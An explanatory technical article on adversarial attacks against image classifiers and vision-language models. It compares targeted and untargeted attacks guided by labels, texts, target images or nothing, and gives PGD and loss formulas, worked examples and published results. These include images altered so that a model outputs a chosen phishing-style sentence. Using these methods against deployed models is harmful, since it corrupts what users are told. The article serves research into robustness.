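# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Attacks, and Whether a Label, an Image or Nothing Guides Them

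## What is the difference between a targeted and an untargeted attack?

An adversarial attack on an image model changes a picture slightly to make the model get it wrong. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose. The model may be a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. For both kinds of model, the attacker needs some information about how to change the picture. This guidance, which many papers call supervision, can be a label or a text, a second image, or nothing beyond the picture itself.

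In face recognition, untargeted attacks are called dodging and targeted attacks are called impersonation. A shopper who dislikes surveillance cameras only needs dodging, which makes the system mistake her for anyone else. A thief with a stolen phone needs impersonation, because the system must identify him as the phone's owner. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried both with printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They computed a colour pattern for the frames, printed it for about 22 cents and fixed it to real glasses, which three of them wore in front of a camera. The two networks they attacked could recognise 10 and 143 people respectively.

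Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs, though one wearer needed larger frames to manage it against the smaller network. Impersonation worked in 16% to 100%. The larger network never recognised one author when she tried to dodge it, but she passed for Colin Powell in only 16% of her photographs, while a colleague passed for John Malkovich in all of his. The test involved three people in a room without outside windows, so it can't tell us much about cameras in the street. But impersonation was also less reliable than dodging when the team edited the pixels directly. On a network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, dodging with the frames always worked and impersonation worked 92% of the time. The team guessed that other people's faces sit between the attacker and some targets, so the change has to cross several boundaries instead of one.

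### Budget, gradient and a single pixel

The glasses changed a few pixels a great deal, whereas most research on adversarial examples changes every pixel very little. The most that any pixel may change is called the perturbation budget, ε. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by up to eight levels.

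To use that budget well, the attacker relies on the same tools that trained the network, a loss and its gradient. The loss measures how far the network's output is from a given answer. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to a label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased.

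Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest use of the gradient, which is to move every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. They explained that this works because many small changes add up. Suppose one unit of a network adds up all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, scaled to run from 0 to 1, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already compared random and adversarial changes to handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that coined the term "adversarial examples". 51% of the digits were still classified correctly under random noise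 that left them barely readable, but none were under adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong.

One big step is crude, because the gradient changes as the picture does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps instead and pulled each pixel back whenever it left the budget. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

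$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the source image (the picture under attack), $x_k$ is the altered image after $k$ steps (which still looks like $x$ to people), $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Take a single pixel with the value 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 3. The pixel may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Say the gradient of the correct label's loss at this pixel is +0.002, so that brightening it makes the correct label slightly less probable. The attack ignores the 0.002, keeps the plus sign, and moves the pixel to 123. Every other pixel has moved as well, so the attack computes the gradient afresh. If the sign is still positive the pixel goes to 126, and then to 129, which is one level too far. The clipping rule brings it back:

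$$\min\{255,\; 120+8,\; \max\{0,\; 120-8,\; 129\}\} = 128$$

The limits of 0 and 255 keep the result a valid image, so a pixel that starts at 252 can rise to at most 255, whatever the budget. A targeted attack takes steps that lower the loss for the chosen label. If that loss also has a gradient of +0.002 at our pixel, the first step lowers the pixel to 117.

PGD became the usual benchmark largely because of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from random starting points within the perturbation budget, up to 100,000 for a single image, and the runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used small images of digits and everyday objects, and they acknowledged that gradient steps could miss a rare,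 much worse perturbation.

### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and explains that studying this case shows how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. With black-box access, the attacker has no weights or gradients and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

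A black-box attacker can still compute the adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and try it on the victim. Success on a model the example wasn't computed for is called transfer. Szegedy's group reported it from the start, in 2013. They computed adversarial digits for one small network, which misclassified all of them. A second network, with half as many units in its hidden layers, misclassified only 20% of them, but stronger random noise caused no errors.

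### The two goals as optimisation problems

The original formulation was a targeted one. Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a given label. Most later work turns this round, fixes the budget, and asks how far the loss can go within it. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, write the two goals in that form. With $\delta$ for the perturbation, $f$ for the model and $t$ for the output the attacker chose, they amount to:

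$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y) \qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), t)$$

In both attacks, no entry of $\delta$ may exceed ε. An untargeted attack increases the loss on the correct label $y$, while a targeted attack decreases the loss on a chosen label $t$. Success depends on the model's output, not on the loss. The untargeted attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, and the targeted attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta) = t$.

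In classification, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, because the chosen label $t$ is wrong and a model that outputs it has made an error. An untargeted success is not always a targeted one, because most wrong labels are not $t$. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats both kinds of attack as aimed at a set of labels. On a task with 1,000 classes, the untargeted attacker's set has 999 labels and the targeted attacker's has one. So if a targeted attack can succeed on an image within a given budget, an untargeted attack can too.

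The extra errors may not matter much. Kurakin and colleagues complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many similar classes, can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog being classified as another. To get more interesting ones, they targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. Even with fairly small changes to the images, this attack left most of them misclassified. That result counts any wrong label, as in an untargeted attack, so it doesn't show how often the network chose the target class.

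The subset rule depends on the model giving exactly one answer. Many face recognition systems compare two photographs rather than choosing from a list of names. They declare a match if the two are similar enough, so one altered photograph can match both the attacker and the person she imitates. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, measured how often this happens. In one of their tests, a standard impersonation attack succeeded on 25.6% of attempts, averaged over victim models other than the surrogate. The same images dodged recognition 2.2% of the time on one of those models and 18.2% on another, so many of the images matched both the target and the attacker. A free-text answer can likewise mention both the old content and the new, so the rule for counting successes matters more for free text than for a classifier.

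### Goal and guidance are separate choices

The formulas so far use labels, but an attack doesn't need them. Most image models contain an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so an attacker can use distances between embeddings to guide the attack. In the table below, $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is a distance between two embeddings, and $x_t$ is a target image, whose content the attacker wants the model to report.

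| Goal | Guided by a label or text | Guided by a target image | Guided by the source image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | The attack makes the correct answer less probable. $\max_\delta L(f(x+\delta), y)$ | The attack pulls the embedding towards that of some other image, and any wrong output counts. $\min_\delta D(E(x+\delta), E(x_t))$ | The attack pushes the embedding away from where it started. $\max_\delta D(E(x+\delta), E(x))$ |
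| **Targeted** | The attack makes the chosen answer more probable. $\min_\delta L(f(x+\delta), t)$ | The attack pulls the embedding towards that of an image showing the chosen content. $\min_\delta D(E(x+\delta), E(x_t))$ | The source image names no target, so a rule has to supply one, such as the least likely class. $t = \arg\min_{y} p(y \mid x)$ |

Whether an attack is targeted doesn't determine whether it uses labels or text, as the two face recognition papers show. Sharif and colleagues used labels for both goals. They raised the loss for the wearer's own name to dodge recognition (untargeted) and lowered the loss for the target's name to impersonate someone (targeted). Zhou's team used photographs instead of names. For impersonation, they moved the embedding of the attacker's photograph towards that of a photograph of the target, and for dodging, they moved it away from that of the attacker's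 own unaltered photograph.

In the target-image column, the two formulas are identical and only the rule for success differs. The bottom right cell is nearly empty. With Kurakin's rule, the attacker doesn't pick the target class directly. The rule selects the least likely class, and the attack then proceeds as an ordinary label-guided one.

When an attack involves a training stage, "label-free" may describe only that stage. For example, *VisInject* (2026) describes AnyAttack as training its noise generator without task labels but still using a target image when it attacks.

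### The parts of a vision-language model

Later attacks differ in which part of a vision-language model they use. Most such models have the same three parts, which *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes in order. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, roughly one for each small patch. A connecting layer converts these into the kind of embedding that the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted embeddings and the user's question to produce its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

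The encoder is often ready-made. *MS-Resampler* (2026) names CLIP as a standard choice. CLIP is a family of paired image and text encoders trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. The connecting layer is usually small. According to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), the open model LLaVA uses a two-layer network that keeps one embedding per patch, while Qwen2.5-VL first merges each group of four neighbouring patches. Other designs reduce the whole picture to a fixed number of embeddings, which is 64 in the early model Flamingo, according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026). *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) notes that a minority of models instead mix image information into the language model's own layers.

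An attacker who wants a particular sentence as output can compute the gradient through all three parts, but this means running the whole model backwards at every step. An attacker who steers by embeddings needs only the encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used the encoder alone for both targeted and untargeted attacks on four open models, in which it held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. In one example, a picture of a military tank altered this way led the full model to describe an ambulance. They add that an image computed on a public encoder can be used against any system built on the same encoder. The number of systems exposed therefore depends on how many share encoders, and not all do. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, describes an open model whose developers replaced the usual encoders with their own.

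## What does a label or a target text tell the attack?

A classifier gives every label on its list a score, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of one of these probabilities. Because the total depends on every score, an attack on one label's probability also pushes on the scores of the others.

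Suppose a network gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.70 for "husky", 0.25 for "malamute" (a similar sled dog) and 0.05 for "cat". Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of cross-entropy. For the label named in the loss, the gradient with respect to its score is its probability minus 1. For every other label, it is simply that label's probability. An untargeted attack follows the gradient of the correct label's loss upwards, so it pushes the three scores by:

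$$(0.70-1,\; 0.25,\; 0.05) = (-0.30,\; +0.25,\; +0.05)$$

"Malamute" gets five times as much upward push as "cat". If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, and then again by a newly computed push, "malamute" would lead with 54% and "cat" would still be below 7%. The attack moves toward "malamute", which the attacker didn't choose, because that label had the second-highest score at the start.

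A targeted attack that wants "cat" follows the gradient of that label's loss downwards:

$$(-0.70,\; -0.25,\; 1-0.05) = (-0.70,\; -0.25,\; +0.95)$$

This attack pushes "malamute" down too, even though a malamute would have been the easier error to cause. After two such moves, "cat" leads with 45%. In a real attack, all three scores depend on the same pixels, so they can't change independently.

Even so, in practice untargeted attacks often move a picture into the class the model had ranked second. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, used CLIP as a classifier by comparing each picture's embedding with those of texts such as "A photo of a cat". They noted the second most likely label for small photographs in ten classes, then ran an untargeted attack. In most cases that label became the new answer. The same tendency explains why Kurakin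 and colleagues saw one breed of sled dog classified as another.

### Where an untargeted attack gets its label

The label treated as correct can come from the dataset or from the model's own prediction. If the model classifies the unaltered picture correctly, the two labels are the same and so is the attack. But suppose the photograph above shows a malamute, so the model's prediction of "husky" is wrong. An attack on the true label makes "malamute" even less likely, and the mistake remains. An attack on the predicted label makes "husky" less likely and "malamute" more likely, which may correct the mistake.

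Using the true labels, though it looks safer, can give misleading results when the model has trained on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on pictures altered in a single step, using the sign of the gradient of the true label's loss, and found that it classified such pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. A step of this kind makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the true label, and they believe the network learned to recognise the label from the change itself.

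They called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the true label. They also tested an older classifier of handwritten digits and found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed these because the attack caused far more errors than that. For one-step attacks, they recommended using the model's own predicted label instead of the true one.

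An attack can also avoid using the true label by aiming at the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples of this kind. With a budget of 8/255, it classified 74.5% of them correctly, slightly below its 77.6% on unaltered photographs, so there was no sign of leaking. But the training protected only against the one-step attack. When the attack took several small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without the extra training.

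Surprisingly, in their results for that ordinary network, aiming at one particular class produced more errors than accepting any error. With a budget of 16/255, many small steps towards the least likely class left the network with 0.7% accuracy, while the same number of steps away from the correct label left it with 25.9%. The untargeted goal is no harder, since every picture that the network assigns to the least likely class is also an untargeted success. The untargeted attack therefore failed to find errors that existed within its budget. Raising that budget from 2/255 to 16/255 only lowered accuracy from 31.4% to 25.9%.

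### Why cross-entropy can stall

One possible cause is the loss itself. In the husky example, the untargeted push on the correct label's score was 0.30, which is 1 minus the label's probability, so the push shrinks as the network becomes more confident in that label. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small push does no harm unless the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves no sign to follow. By contrast, the push towards an unlikely label starts close to its maximum of 1.

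Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that rounding had made a defence called defensive distillation look effective. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first one, and divides all scores by a constant such as 100 during training. The scores are not divided when the network is used, so they are far too large. Their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in a network trained without distillation.

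If the scores in the husky example are multiplied by 100, "husky" is still the most probable label, but the probability of "malamute" drops from 0.25 to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, close to the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can hold. The untargeted push shrinks with it. Targeted attacks also failed on distilled networks, because they computed their gradients through probabilities that had already been rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by 100 to undo the scaling made one older attack work again but not the one-step attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

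Their own solution was to skip the probabilities and compare raw scores. This is the margin loss. They gave it only in a targeted form, and Croce and Hein write out the untargeted one. With $z_i$ for the score of label $i$:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\delta}\Big(\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y\Big) \qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta}\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

In the untargeted form, the margin is the best wrong label's score minus the correct label's. For the husky it starts at −1.03, the logarithm of 0.25/0.70, and becomes positive when "malamute" overtakes "husky". The push on the three scores is (−1, +1, 0). In the targeted form, the margin is the strongest other label's score minus the chosen label's. For "cat" it starts at 2.64, and the push is (−1, 0, +1). The constant κ sets how far the chosen label must lead before the attack stops. If the scores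 are 100 times larger, the margins become −103 and 264, but the push stays the same size.

Carlini and Wagner used this loss to find adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. They also compared the same margin computed from probabilities and from raw scores on an ordinary digit classifier. Against the hardest target class for each digit, the version with probabilities succeeded on 18% to 53% of images, depending on how they kept the pixel values valid, while the version with scores always succeeded. Cross-entropy also always succeeded on this network, but it needed larger changes to the image. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) attributes the advantage of raw scores to the fact that they change roughly in proportion to the input, while the loss can change exponentially.

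Defensive distillation was an extreme case, but the choice of loss also matters for more typical defences. Croce and Hein ran the same attack with different losses on 43 classifiers trained to resist small changes. The classifiers kept an average accuracy of 54.0% under cross-entropy and 49.5% under the margin loss, so a tester who used only cross-entropy would have overestimated their robustness by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. One of these networks had very large scores, and its gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack on it far more effective.

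The margin loss can also fail when one of its two scores changes much faster than the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes how the attack then follows that score and ends at an input the network still classifies correctly. Very large scores can also cause problems, because the margin grows with them. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the husky this gives −1.03/2.64 = −0.39, and multiplying all scores by 100 would not change this result. Their version lowered average accuracy only slightly further, to 48.5%, but it failed less badly on individual models. A simpler loss, which only raises the chosen label's score, is used mainly for attacks that must transfer to other models.

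### From one label to a whole sentence

A vision-language model has no short list of answers, but it does choose each token from a fixed vocabulary. Producing a sentence is therefore a series of classifications, and an attack can add up their losses. For a caption $y$ with $m$ tokens and a question $q$, the loss is:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, q, x)$$

Each term measures how probable the caption's next token is, given the picture, the question and the earlier tokens. An untargeted attack raises the sum for a correct caption, and a targeted attack lowers it for a chosen sentence.

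Suppose the target is the sentence "Please reset your password", with each word counted as one token, and the model gives "Please" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of a caption. It then gives "reset" 0.1, "your" 0.5 and "password" 0.9, each conditional on the words before it. The four losses are 6.9, 2.3, 0.7 and 0.1, so the first word accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Once the altered picture makes the model begin with "Please", the language patterns it learned in training help produce much of the rest.

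Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tested both goals with this loss. Their victim was OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters that is now of mostly historical interest. They had white-box access and used a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For the untargeted attack they measured the quality of the captions with CIDEr, a score based on the words and phrases that a caption shares with captions written by people. The worst possible CIDEr score is 0, and good captions can score above 100. The targeted attack counted as a success only if the output contained the exact target sentence. These are their results for 100 photographs with a budget of just 1/255:

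| Gradient steps | Untargeted: CIDEr score (lower means worse captions) | Targeted: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Ten steps ruined many captions but never produced the chosen sentence. However, the two columns measure different things, because one wrong word can lower a caption's score only partly, while a nearly correct sentence counts as a failure for the targeted attack.

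In a larger test with 500 steps, the untargeted attack lowered the CIDEr score from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein got an average score of 3.0 when they assigned correct captions to photographs at random, so at 4/255 the model's captions matched the pictures less well than captions of other pictures did. The errors were also much stranger than mistaking a husky for a malamute. At 1/255, the model described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a Japanese meal as Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration. At 4/255, one caption was just "spider web" repeated. These errors may arise because the formula measures each token after the correct earlier tokens, so it puts no limit on what the model writes after its first wrong word.

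The targeted attack's success depended heavily on the target sentence. "Please reset your password" appeared in 52% of outputs at 1/255 and in all of them at 4/255, while a longer sentence about side effects of vaccination appeared in only 4% and 84%. Schlarmann and Hein attribute the difference to length, which is plausible, but the two sentences also differ in subject, so the comparison can't confirm it.

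*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) used the same two losses on the open model LLaVA-1.5. When the model had its ordinary CLIP encoder, the targeted attack, run for up to 10,000 steps, succeeded nearly always at both 4/255 and 8/255, although the test covered only 25 photographs with three target captions each. An encoder adversarially trained to stay close to the original CLIP resisted some of these attacks at 4/255 but few at 8/255. Encoders trained on adversarial examples from a very large collection of images and texts largely stopped the attacks.

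### Many captions are correct

A picture of a husky has one correct label in a classifier's list, but people can describe it in many ways. An untargeted attack that makes "a dog lying in the snow" improbable may lead the model to write "a husky resting outdoors", so the loss rises but the caption is still correct. Schlarmann and Hein used one reference caption per picture. For questions about pictures, they had to choose the label from several people's answers. In one dataset these often included "unanswerable", which they avoided unless more than half the people had given it.

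Six months later, *Robust CLIP* (2024) replaced this single attack with a series of attacks and found the series much stronger. Malik and colleagues measured the difference on LLaVA with several encoders. Their simpler attack used one correct caption. The stronger one used several, then repeated the attack with more precise arithmetic on the images where it had failed. With the ordinary CLIP encoder and a budget of 8/255, the CIDEr score was 6.3 under the simpler attack and 1.6 under the stronger one. With the adversarially trained encoder that stays close to CLIP, the score fell from 48.6 to 17.9, so the simpler attack had made this encoder look much more robust than it was. Some of the gap may come from the extra precision and the repeated attempts rather than the additional captions.

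### Captions as guidance for the encoder

Captions can also guide an attack that never runs the language model. CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, so an attacker can push a picture's embedding away from those of its captions. Zheng and colleagues do this with ordinary cross-entropy, using the similarity between the picture and each text as that text's score. If $w_j$ is the embedding of text $j$, and $M$ is the set of $n$ texts that match the picture, the attack solves:

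$$\max_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} \log \frac{\exp\big(E(x+\delta)\cdot w_i\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(E(x+\delta)\cdot w_j\big)}$$

As in the husky example, the picture's embedding moves away from its own captions and towards the nearest text that doesn't describe the picture. Without text, an attack can only push the embedding away from its starting point, and most directions don't lead to any particular wrong answer.

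With a perturbation budget of 2/255 and ten steps, an attack without text guidance lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.3% to 15.3%. Guiding the attack with the class names lowered it to 0.004%. A single guided step lowered it to 5.5%, further than ten unguided steps did.

Zheng and colleagues also tried several kinds of text on a search task in which CLIP has to find a caption that belongs to a photograph. CLIP's first choice was correct for 81.5% of the photographs before the attack and for 25.6% after the unguided attack. Guiding the attack with the photographs' own captions reduced this to 0%, but that attack pushed each photograph away from the same captions that counted as correct answers. A fairer comparison uses simple texts built from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which requires no captions. The attack pushed each photograph away from the five texts that CLIP found most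 similar to it, and CLIP's first choice was then correct for 11.5% of the photographs. With 80 class names from another dataset, the figure was 16.6%. Text guidance therefore helps the attack even when nobody has described the picture, and a larger list of names helps more.

The advantage also depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues attacked an older model that answers questions by choosing among 3,128 possible answers, using the model's own prediction as the label. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 52.8% without guidance and to 48.7% with it, a difference of only four points. In a task where another model had to judge whether a sentence fitted a pair of pictures, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 63.1% without guidance and to 0.9% when the correct answer guided the attack, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Because this task has only two possible answers, pushing the model away from the correct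 one is the same as pushing it toward the other, so untargeted and targeted attacks are equivalent here.

### What words can't specify

A classifier's fixed list of labels limits both targeted and untargeted attacks. If a classifier has only ten animal labels, a targeted attack can't make it output "ambulance", and an untargeted attack can only move the picture among those ten. CLIP doesn't have this limit because an attacker can write new texts for it, but captions that describe particular pictures take work to collect. Flickr30k, a common test set, has 31,783 photographs with five captions each, or almost 160,000 in total.

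An attacker can reduce this work by using captions only in training. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) use pairs of pictures and captions to compute a single perturbation, pushing the embeddings of the altered pictures away from those of both the original pictures and their captions. They can then add the perturbation to any new picture without needing a caption for it.

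A chosen sentence has a different drawback, since the loss depends on its exact wording. In *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), the attack tries to make the open model Qwen2.5-VL describe ordinary photographs as "A coconut." That target is three tokens from the model's vocabulary of 152,064, and the attack raises the probability of those three in that order. If the model tended to write "This picture shows a coconut" instead, the loss could still be high even though the altered picture had conveyed the right content. The attack would then use part of its budget on phrasing. A model with a different vocabulary may also split the sentence differently, so the attacker would have to set up the loss again. An attacker can avoid depending on exact words by moving the picture's embedding towards that of the target text, as *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate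 Projector* (2025) does when it adapts older classifier attacks to vision-language models.

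## Does a target image guide better than a target text?

An attacker can also use a target image, which has no wording at all. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked classifiers this way years before vision-language models became common. They altered a source image until one layer of the network responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated picture. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $k$ produces for an image $x$, and $x_t$ is the target image, the attack solves:

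$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \phi_k(x+\delta) - \phi_k(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation budget was usually 10/255.

A label-guided attack has an easier task than an image-guided one, because it succeeds anywhere in the region where the target label has the highest score, and that region can be very large. Sabour and colleagues mostly aimed at the layer just before the class scores. In their main network this layer has 4,096 numbers, and they tried to match all of them to the target image's values. Although the attack did not use classes, the network assigned the altered picture to the target image's class in 95% of 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, and never to the source image's class. On the other networks they tried, the altered picture received the target image's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

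The altered pictures matched the target image in much more than class. The attack reduced the distance to the target image's representation to 12% of its starting value on average. In 71 of 100 cases, the altered picture also had the same three nearest neighbours as the target image among the training pictures of that class. The network gave label-guided adversarial examples the intended wrong class, but their representations weren't close even to their nearest neighbour among real pictures of that class.

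However, we can infer little about other networks from a close match on one. Sabour and colleagues could match the target about as closely on a network with random, untrained weights, so the match doesn't depend on anything the network has learned about pictures. When they showed the altered pictures to other trained networks, 54% were misclassified, but usually not as the target image's class, so the attack carried over mainly as an untargeted one.

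### The first comparison on vision-language models

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared text and image guidance directly. Their method is usually called AttackVLM. It starts from a target sentence such as "A lamb is eating food in the trough" and uses it in one of two ways. Text guidance moves the source image's embedding towards the embedding of the sentence. Image guidance first gives the sentence to a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, and then moves the source image's embedding towards that of the generated picture. With $E$ for the surrogate's image encoder, $w_t$ for the embedding of the target sentence and $x_t$ for the generated picture, the two attacks solve:

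$$\text{text:}\quad \max_{\delta}\; E(x+\delta)\cdot w_t \qquad\qquad \text{image:}\quad \max_{\delta}\; E(x+\delta)\cdot E(x_t)$$

All embeddings have length 1, so each product is a similarity score. It is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker runs the text-to-image model once per target and doesn't need its gradients. Zhao and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the generated images with the real photographs that the target captions originally described.

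They paired ImageNet photographs with random captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and used a budget of 8/255. They first measured similarity on the surrogate itself, the CLIP model ViT-B/32. The unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their target captions. Image guidance raised this to 0.302 and text guidance to 0.570. Text guidance was bound to do well here because it directly maximises this similarity. Image guidance had little room to do better, since the generated pictures themselves scored only 0.313.

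For the second measurement, Zhao and colleagues asked six open victim models what the image showed and compared each answer with the target sentence, averaging the similarity over five CLIP text encoders. These scores compare texts, so they are on a different scale from the surrogate's scores. Even unrelated descriptions get about 0.4 to 0.46, as the column for unaltered images shows. The scores leave out a second stage, in which the attacker queries the victim.

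| Victim | Unaltered image | Text guidance | Image guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

Image guidance scored higher than text guidance on every victim, though it scored lower on the surrogate. But on Img2Prompt and LLaVA, neither attack did much better than no attack. The largest gap, on BLIP, may be wrong. The text-guided scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals for all five text encoders, although BLIP-2 has about 16 times as many parameters, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

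### Why the order reversed

One of two reasons Zhao and colleagues suggest is that models like CLIP may treat a sentence as a bag of words, so that "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" get similar embeddings. This can't explain much of the result. An attack that lost the word order would still get the dog and the cat into the answer, but LLaVA's answers under the text-guided attack were hardly closer to the target sentence than its answers about the unaltered photographs.

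Their other explanation is overfitting, where the attack exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share. The surrogate's scores support this, with 0.570 for the text-guided pictures and only 0.313 for pictures that really show what the sentence describes. CLIP's training only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so even a good match can have low similarity. Images and texts can therefore occupy separate regions of the embedding space, and a text-guided attack aims at a point where no ordinary picture lies.

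Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, one for "husky", one for "coconut" and one that is high for texts and zero for ordinary pictures. A photograph of a husky is (1, 0, 0), a photograph of a coconut is (0, 1, 0), and the text "a coconut" is (0, 0.31, 0.95). An image-guided attack on the husky can reach (0, 1, 0) at best, which has a similarity of 0.31 to the text. A text-guided attack can reach a similarity of 0.59 with the embedding (0.80, 0.10, 0.59), but it does so mainly by raising the third number, and the picture is still mostly a husky. If the victim's encoder doesn't respond to the same change, the model will still report a husky.

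Text guidance largely catches up with image guidance when the victim uses the surrogate's image encoder, as expected if overfitting to that encoder is the problem. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* later repeated both of AttackVLM's attacks, using each victim's own image encoder as the surrogate. On MiniGPT-4, text guidance raised the score by 0.274 and image guidance by 0.288, compared with 0.026 and 0.105 in 2023. On LLaVA, the increases were 0.221 and 0.243, compared with 0.009 and 0.012 in 2023. The later attacks also took twice as many steps, but that is unlikely to account for such a large change. LLaVA's apparent resistance in 2023 probably came from a poor match between surrogate and victim.

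Some of the gap remained even with a shared encoder. When GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the target sentence, image guidance succeeded more often than text guidance on all five victims, by 5.5 to 12.7 percentage points. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference on UniDiffuser, which uses the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32. Text guidance succeeded on 48.2% of images and image guidance on 72.1%.

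The separation between images and texts could explain the remaining difference. In a vision-language model, the language model learns from the embeddings of ordinary pictures. An image-guided attack produces an embedding close to one of these, much as Sabour and colleagues' altered pictures ended up among the neighbours of their target image. A text-guided attack on the same encoder can produce an embedding unlike any the language model met in training. This is a plausible guess, but these experiments didn't test it directly.

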